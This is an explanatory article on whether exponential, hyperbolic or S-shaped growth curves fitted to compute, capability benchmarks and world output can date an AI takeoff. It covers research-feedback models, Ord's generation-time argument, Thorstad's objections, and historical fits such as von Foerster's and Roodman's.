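# Exponential and hyperbolic growth in AI forecasting: can compute and capability curves date an AI takeoff?

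## What is the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and what do forecasters project?

AI forecasters often take a quantity with a long record, such as the computation used to train the largest AI models, fit a curve to it, and extend the curve until it crosses some level that seems to matter. Many of them try to date a takeoff, a period in which AI capability, or the economy through AI, grows far faster than before. Forecasts from about 2016 to 2022 commonly dated AI able to cause a takeoff to between 2050 and 2070. Forecasts now range from 2027 to around mid-century. The 2027 forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is for AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers.

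Part of that spread comes from the shape of the curve. Two curves can nearly match for twenty years and still give dates more than a century apart for the same event.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. Under exponential growth the doubling time is constant. The rule is

dA/dt = kA

in which A is the quantity, dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and k is a fixed number. Money at compound interest obeys this rule, since twice the balance earns twice the interest. The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value, and the doubling time is ln 2/k, or roughly 0.69/k. A quantity that grows at 3.5% a year therefore doubles about every 20 years for as long as the rule holds. It eventually becomes enormous, but at every date it is still a finite number.

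Hyperbolic growth comes from a small change to the rule:

dA/dt = kA²

The percentage growth rate is now kA instead of k, so it rises as A rises. The solution is A(t) = 1/(k(t* − t)). As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks to zero and A grows without bound. Mathematicians call t* a finite-time singularity. Each doubling of A takes half the time remaining before t*.

Suppose two quantities both start at 1. One grows hyperbolically and is 40 years from its singular date, while the other grows exponentially, doubling every 20 years.

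| Years elapsed | Hyperbolic quantity | Its growth rate at that moment | Exponential quantity | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% a year | 1 | 3.5% a year |
| 20 | 2 | 5% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 4 | 10% | 2.8 | 3.5% |
| 35 | 8 | 20% | 3.4 | 3.5% |
| 37.5 | 16 | 40% | 3.7 | 3.5% |
| 38.75 | 32 | 80% | 3.8 | 3.5% |
| 40 | infinite | infinite | 4 | 3.5% |

For the first twenty years the exponential quantity is ahead, but never by more than about 6%. After that the hyperbolic quantity grows much faster. It passes 1,000 about two weeks before year 40, while the exponential quantity does not reach 1,000 until year 199.

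Both equations belong to one family, dA/dt = kA^r, where r is the growth exponent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth is linear when r = 0, quadratic when r = ½, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1, which means it reaches infinity at a finite date, t*. The general hyperbola is C/(t* − t) raised to the power 1/(r − 1), and each doubling takes a fixed share of the time remaining before t*. That share is half when r is 2, but only 29% when r is 1.5 and about 7% when r is 1.1. Hyperbolic growth therefore need not reach its singularity soon. With r at 1.1 and a first doubling of 20 years, the singularity is about 300 years away, and the first few doublings are nearly indistinguishable from exponential growth.

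The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied the same arithmetic to AI in 1985. If AI systems do all the research that keeps chips doubling in speed, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, which halves the wait for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

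Super-exponential growth is any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. It includes hyperbolic growth, and the two are the same within the family dA/dt = kA^r, but Ord gives an example from outside the family that is super-exponential and not hyperbolic. If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage rate is log A, which rises without limit. A then grows as a double exponential (an exponential of an exponential), which is very fast but finite at every date, so there is no singularity. Whether a real feedback loop, with AI improving AI, could produce faster growth than this depends largely on how short each round of the loop can become.

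A singularity in this sense is a property of a formula. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the model stops fitting before t*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people commonly use "the Singularity" more loosely for any rapid AI takeoff, including those whose equations contain no singularity.

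The S-curve is what growth looks like when it runs into a limit. Its standard equation, the logistic, takes the exponential rule and subtracts a term that starts out tiny:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the percentage growth rate is still 99% of k, so the curve is practically exponential. When A reaches half of K, the rate has fallen to half of k, and the curve then flattens towards the ceiling. Genewein and colleagues expect hyperbolic growth to slow in a similar way, because frictions in finite systems typically reduce growth rates well before the singular date. Ord argues that a hyperbola can still be useful if it fits for only a short time, because it might cover a very large range of capability in that time, since so much of its rise comes at the end.

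### Why a J-curve settles nothing

On an ordinary chart, where each step up the vertical axis adds the same amount, exponential and hyperbolic growth both make a J-curve that is flat for a long time and then steep. The "knee" of an exponential depends on the scale of the chart, so it is a mistake to ask whether the world has reached it, as people often do. If the 20-year doubling from the table is drawn on an axis that stops at 1,000 instead of 100, the curve has the same shape but its knee is 66 years later. Unlike an exponential, a hyperbola does have a special date, t*, but a J shape alone isn't enough to tell which kind of curve it is.

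Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth look different on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies by the same amount, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. Exponential growth becomes a straight line with slope k, because every doubling takes the same time. Hyperbolic growth bends upwards, with a slope of 1/(t* − t) when r = 2. An S-curve starts straight and then bends towards the horizontal. Plotting 1/A against time also identifies the r = 2 hyperbola, which becomes a straight line sloping down to zero at t*. Either chart would distinguish the curves if the data were clean, but with a few dozen scattered points, the bend can be smaller than the scatter.

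### What forecasters extend

Some forecasts project inputs to AI. Chip capacity is the total computing power of existing chips, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so effective compute multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends: computation per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, hardware spending grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency improves about 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a factor of 10 a year, equivalent to a doubling time of 3.6 months. Extrapolating this rate assumes that all three trends continue. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and double every five and a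 half months.

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. It doesn't measure AI directly, but an economic takeoff would have to appear in it, and economic historians have estimated it for periods long before computing records begin.

The remaining quantities are attempts to measure what AI models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first works out how long human experts take to do each task in a large set, mostly by paying experts to do the tasks and timing them. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures by task length, and finds the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

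The term "time horizon" misleads people. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Nor does a model with a two-hour horizon have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

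A single test of AI, or benchmark, stops being informative once models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many tests into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates it from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, and uses models that have taken several of them to work out which benchmarks are harder. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

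expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can respond very differently to the same progress. When a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on one called WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

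The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Like degrees Celsius, the scale has no natural zero, so a doubling time for ECI is meaningless. Forecasters project it in points per year.

Pretraining loss measures something more basic, which is how well a base model predicts text. A base model is a language model before the further training that turns it into an assistant. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations.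 In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure, and he published the company's own figures alongside the argument.

### Three claims inside one forecast

A dated forecast of takeoff can make up to three separate claims: that a trend will continue, that it will accelerate, and that reaching a particular level on it amounts to a takeoff. Writers often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

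*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, describes a forecast that illustrates the difference between assuming steady exponential growth and allowing for acceleration. At the time of the forecast, the longest measured time horizon on software tasks was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and growth at that rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours because the latest doublings might have been quicker than the long-run average, but later concluded that the forecast was still too low.

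Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising, so a single acceleration is not enough to show it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. That single change in slope could come from a one-time increase in the rate of progress.

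Curve-fitting cannot establish whether a given level on the curve would amount to a takeoff, even if the data and the fitted trend are accurate. METR warns that an 8-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The human times are those of capable newcomers, who lack the background knowledge of someone who has been in the job for years. Most paid work is messier than these tasks.

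The choice of level affects the date much more under exponential growth than under hyperbolic growth. On the exponential in the table, raising the level from 100 to 1,000 delays the date from year 133 to year 199, while on the hyperbola the same change adds about four months. Forecasters who believe in a hyperbola can therefore be vague about what counts as a takeoff, provided they have t* right. Those who expect a steady exponential need to specify an exact level and have a good reason for choosing it, because their date depends on that choice.

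## What must be true of a feedback loop for growth to become hyperbolic?

A feedback loop makes growth hyperbolic only if the feedback is strong enough. Forecasters usually justify a hyperbola with a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round of work better or faster. But compound interest is also a feedback loop, and it produces ordinary exponential growth.

In dA/dt = kA^r, the growth exponent r measures the strength of the feedback. The percentage growth rate is kA^(r−1), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so percentage growth slows but never stops. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and these shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite at a finite date.

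### Where the growth exponent comes from

Most recent models of AI research borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work and having to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers working at once makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

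With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, the exponent on A is below 1 and growth can't even be exponential. Jones's explanation for steady growth was that technology had let the population grow, which supplied more researchers. (Michael Kremer's hyperbolic model of population, from 1993, has a loop of the same kind.)

AI could supply the researchers much more directly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider AI that does research as well as people do. Let A be the efficiency of its software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so

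L = CA

where C is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation is the familiar one with r = 1 + λ − β.

So r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or when λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research. It compares the extra research that each improvement makes possible with the extra difficulty of finding the next improvement. Confusingly, some papers also use the letter r for this ratio. The ratio and the growth exponent are always on the same side of 1, but they generally differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the ratio is 2 but the growth exponent is 1.3.

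That example also shows that diminishing returns don't rule out hyperbolic growth. In it, researchers duplicate each other's work and ideas keep getting harder to find, but the supply of researchers grows fast enough to keep growth hyperbolic.

A stands for efficiency in this derivation, though, and Ord points out that the result is a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Ord treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. Applying the equation to more capable systems requires assuming that capability gains raise the effective number of researchers in proportion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call that assumption potentially questionable, and it could overstate or understate the value of greater capability. A very large number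 of mediocre researchers may never equal one brilliant one, in which case the assumption understates that value.

Feedback loops can also run through sectors other than software. Davidson and colleagues model several research sectors at once, where progress in one makes research in others more productive and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, they automate all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Returns below 1 in software would therefore not rule out hyperbolic growth if chips and investment could grow too.

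### How large are the returns to research?

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent. If technology is growing at a steady percentage rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. The ratio is 1 if software efficiency and research effort both double every year, and 2 if efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast research effort was growing. It cited an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubles about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and a more informal estimate that the cost of running them halves every 3.6 months. Forethought settled on a doubling time of roughly 6 months for both kinds of efficiency and concluded that software had probably improved faster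 than research effort had grown, which would put the ratio above 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the ratio for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which the loop would fizzle out.

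Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in the data. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume it was constant. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025, spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency grew roughly 3-fold. Those figures imply a ratio of about 0.96.

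In a third calculation, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which puts the ratio at the border value of 1. But the published estimates they list for efficiency growth in frontier models range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining alone, to 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. Combined with their figure for effort, those estimates give ratios from 0.83 to 2.1, so this evidence doesn't establish whether λ is larger than β in AI research.

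Even if the ratio were known precisely, it would not give a date. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. If the doublings kept shortening this way forever, all of them together would take about 19 months.

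The value of λ is a problem because, at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Even if researchers never duplicated any work, doubling their number would only make progress twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents like this unrealistic and hope only that the ratio λ/β is sound. But the timing depends on the difference λ − β. Halving both exponents keeps the ratio at 1.39 but lengthens the 17 months to 32.

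These estimates also assume that labour is the only input that needs to grow. If research depends about twice as heavily on computing power for experiments as on labour, and that computing power is fixed, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall to a third, all below 1.

The condition λ/β > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a version for partial automation, in which the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is the returns to research, λ/β. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Under full automation with L = CA, the last two multiply to 1, which leaves λ/β > 1. With their figures, the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at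 least 15%. They estimate that the recent increase per point is about 9% and think it is rising.

### Solomonoff's intervals and Moravec's

In Solomonoff's 1985 model, chip speeds double after two years, then one year, then six months, and become infinite by year 4. The model rests on the very generous assumptions that each doubling needs the same amount of research work as the last, and that researchers who think twice as fast finish the work in half the time. In Jones's terms, β is 0 and λ is 1, so r is 2.

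The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in papers from 1999 and 2003 that machines don't have to double in speed with every generation for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, but n times as fast is not enough. The table gives the total time for each case if every generation takes the same amount of research work and the first takes two years.

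| Generations completed | Speed doubles each time | Speed grows as n² | Speed grows as n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| Infinitely many | 4.0 | 3.3 | never |

In the last column, the thousandth generation takes less than a day, but the total time still grows without limit as generations are added. Moravec found that the total stays finite only if the speed of the nth generation grows slightly faster than n. It has to grow faster than n log n, faster than n log n log log n, and so on through an endless series of slightly larger functions.

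Both models leave out a great deal. Ord notes that sustaining chip progress has taken more and more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can manufacture a new generation of chips, especially when it needs a new method. Still, the table contains the idea on which the rest of the theory depends. The intervals must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee that.

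### Growth between exponential and hyperbolic

Ord turns this idea into a general test by replacing kA^r with any positive function, so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step of height dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if this integral is finite. When f(A) = A, the integral is infinite because each of the infinitely many doublings takes the same time. When f(A) = A², it equals 1/A₀.

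When f(A) = A log A, A grows as a double exponential and never becomes infinite. Its percentage growth rate rises by the same amount with every doubling, so the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, as in the last column of the table. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to the hyperbolic ones, despite his association with the word "singularity". In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, he argued that a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge, and he thought the long-run data already showed double-exponential growth. Kurzweil and Ord separately reached the same natural interpretation of the equation. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others produce more, in proportion to log A. Their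 combined contribution is then proportional to A log A.

However, growth is double exponential only under narrow conditions. Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, and Ord concedes that a little duplicated effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily push growth out of this range. If AI improved continuously, the double exponential would be mainly of theoretical interest.

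### Improvement comes in rounds

AI improves in steps, because a model can help build the next one only after it is finished. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics. A continuous equation works well enough for a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, where the delay is a fraction of a second, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

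Suppose the rule that gives a hyperbola in continuous time, f(A) = A², is instead applied once per round, adding A² to A each time. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million, and about 10 trillion after six rounds. This is double exponential growth, with no singularity. If every round takes the same time, no choice of f can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

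Infinite growth by a fixed date is possible only if the rounds themselves keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. There is a singularity if and only if

- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite, so that A eventually passes every level.

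If the first sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and if the second is finite, A never exceeds some fixed ceiling. If the first sum is finite and the second is infinite, all the rounds finish by a finite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds shorten as 1/n, there is no singularity, even if each one multiplies A by 2^A. But shortening them slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, does produce a singularity, even when each round adds only 1/n to A and the improvements keep getting smaller. Ord's theorem therefore makes the length of the rounds far more important than the size of the improvements, which is close to the reverse of how the economic models treat them.

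It also means that doubling times can mislead. If a loop always takes six months but delivers one doubling the first time, two the next and four after that, the doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to six weeks, and so on towards zero. On a chart, this would look like growth approaching a date when it becomes infinite. But there is no such date, because the generation time, the time each loop takes, is still six months. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

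### Fast growth with a minimum generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving a model's pretraining takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) in seconds, but a loop that changes only the scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs now last three months or more. Forethought argues that better algorithms could progressively shorten them. This would reduce the generation time, but to satisfy Ord's theorem it would have to keep falling and get arbitrarily close to zero.

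Any minimum time per round, however short, rules out the singularity, but growth could still be overwhelming in practice. If each round doubles A and takes at least a week, A can grow exponentially, doubling 52 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 4.5 quadrillion.

Ord sketches how such a path might look, assuming that each round improves A by a constant factor. Progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential for a while. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually the curve flattens as A approaches a ceiling. Someone who measured only the super-exponential stage might well fit a hyperbola to it, but nothing special would happen on the date the hyperbola gives.

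Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence that a quantity will become infinite at some date. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, its growth would be super-exponential, but it would still be finite at every date.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Harris (2024) summarizes, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could sustain accelerating growth long enough to produce a singularity in the popular sense, with AI many times more intelligent than any human within months or years. He thinks the claim that it could is extraordinary and that its supporters have offered rather thin evidence.

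Several of the reasons concern diminishing returns. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put vastly more labour and capital into research, whose productivity fell 18-fold on one leading estimate. That is a serious problem for Solomonoff, who needs β to be 0, but less so for the models built on Jones's equation, which already include β. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made a similar point in reply to Harris's summary, saying that standard growth models assume strong diminishing returns and still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace human labour and the economy can keep producing more AI. Thorstad answered that he never meant diminishing returns to be decisive. He said they are one of five reasons for doubt, and that believers must produce an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons.

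Thorstad also points to evidence that exponential improvements in hardware bring only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is a good reason not to equate computing power with intelligence, but it isn't evidence against the labour explosion, which needs only a growing number of AI researchers who are already good enough to do the research.

Bottlenecks are harder to answer because they can weaken a loop that starts out strong. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple case in which training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process eventually needs no compute, total efficiency only doubles. Growth may accelerate as it would on a hyperbola while those gains last, but then it stalls, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

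Thorstad argues that a singularity requires greater intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems at every point along the way. He is replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2010 that this relationship holds and gave the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over the average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that the example shows, at best, that the relationship held at one point. Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad, because whether the blow-up integral is finite depends on f(A) all the way to infinity. No measurement over a limited range can therefore confirm a singularity or rule one out.

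But Ord argues that a forecaster only needs a hyperbola to fit over a large enough range of capability, not all the way to infinity. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the tenfold acceleration takes about 8.5 doublings, so the exponents would have to stay roughly constant while software quality improves about 360-fold. That is a large range, but it has a precedent. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

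This reply works against Thorstad's demand that the relationship hold everywhere. It is less convincing about research labour, because the 700-fold improvement came from human research teams of ordinary size. Full automation could multiply the number of researchers far beyond anything in the data, and Jones's equation assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps must wait for others.

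Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise this limit. If it rises as fast as research labour, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation could raise the exponential growth rate without causing lasting acceleration, even with λ/β above 1. Hardly anyone has studied which case applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time and the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

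## Has the world economy grown hyperbolically, and does it still?

The loop of AI improving AI may have a precedent in human history. For thousands of years, a larger population may have produced more ideas, and better ideas about farming may have fed a larger population. If that loop made growth hyperbolic, forecasters of an AI takeoff have a long-running example of such growth. Several researchers have fitted curves to the historical record, but the curves reach infinity in years as different as 2004, 2026, 2030 and 2047.

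### The prediction for November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be an exception. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards, and its growth rate might rise with its size. They fitted the formula

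N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is almost exactly the hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2, and its typical error was only about 7%. It reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, because it was a Friday and von Foerster's birthday.

The actual population was a little over eight billion in 2023, and its growth was slowing. But the formula worked for longer than its reputation suggests. In 1968 it predicted growth of 1.7% a year, and actual growth was 2.1%. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, world population was still ahead of the formula's prediction as late as 1994.

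The population growth rate was already falling by then. It peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020, while under the formula it should have risen to 3% in 1994 and about 15% in 2020. For 2023 the formula gives 54 billion people. A quantity can therefore stay close to a hyperbola for 25 years after its growth rate stops rising, so a close match in level is weak evidence that the growth rate is still rising.

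The formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times their figure for the age of the universe.

### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population data back a million years and gave the hyperbola a two-part economic explanation.

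First, suppose each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful. Any number of people can use the idea of a plough at the same time, unlike the plough itself. Twice as many people should therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast.

Second, most people before about 1800 lived close to subsistence. When technology improved, the extra food supported more people instead of making each person richer, so population rose in step with technology. Together, these assumptions make the percentage growth rate of population proportional to its size, so dN/dt = kN². In the research equation economists now apply to AI, this is the case where the supply of researchers grows as fast as technology and ideas don't get harder to find.

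Even if the loop was real, population may not be the whole explanation. Jones's *Growth Over the Very Long Run* simulates an economy with the same feedback between people and ideas. The most important factor in its transition to modern growth was an increase in the share of output that went to inventors. If Jones is right, the industrial acceleration depended heavily on institutions such as property rights, which a curve fitted to population leaves out.

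### Hanson's separate modes

History might instead consist of a few eras, each with its own constant doubling time. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) tested this idea on 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. In the version revised in 2000, the best hyperbola missed the data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponentials missed by only 1.7%, although it had more adjustable parameters to help it fit.

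| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it began to dominate | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The model allows each switch between modes to be abrupt or gradual. The fitted switch to farming is abrupt, which Hanson attributes to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour. The switch to industry is so gradual that, in this fit, the industrial mode's contribution doesn't overtake the farming mode's until 2020. Hanson also tried a plain sum of exponentials. That version needed four, including one between farming and industry with a 58-year doubling time, and it gave a current doubling time of 15 years.

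The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar jump, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson illustrates this with a new mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041. Within six years, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had since two million BC.

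Hanson's method is much less informative about when this might happen. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before the 2000 revision. Hanson got a date of 2072 by using the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode, and 2067, 2075 or 2120 by counting the doublings differently.

Hanson also refitted the models using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model, which Hanson preferred, predicted 22-fold growth because it put the switch to industry 40 years too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was still almost exactly right. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than those of growth rates.

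There have been only two or three past transitions to learn from, so a forecast of the next one is little more than an analogy. The abstract of the paper's later version says the pattern "weakly suggests" that Hanson's next growth mode could appear within a century.

### Roodman's random hyperbola

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) returned to a single accelerating curve but allowed for randomness in history. He used estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first is $1.6 billion, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. The last is $73.6 trillion.

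Leaving out the randomness, Roodman's rule is

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B

where s and B are constants. The growth exponent r is 1 + B, so growth is hyperbolic if B is above 0. Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. In von Foerster's formula, each doubling of the population doubles its growth rate.

Roodman then let random shocks hit GWP at every moment. Because the growth rate depends on GWP, a shock affects all later growth. An early plague can delay an industrial revolution by centuries, and an early invention can bring it forward. In a sample of twenty simulated histories, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE.

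When Roodman ran 10,000 simulations from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and the median year of explosion was 1527. In simulations starting from GWP in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Under the model, the chance that growth never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That figure allows for random events and imprecise estimates of the model's constants, but it assumes that the equation is correct, which is the main thing in doubt.

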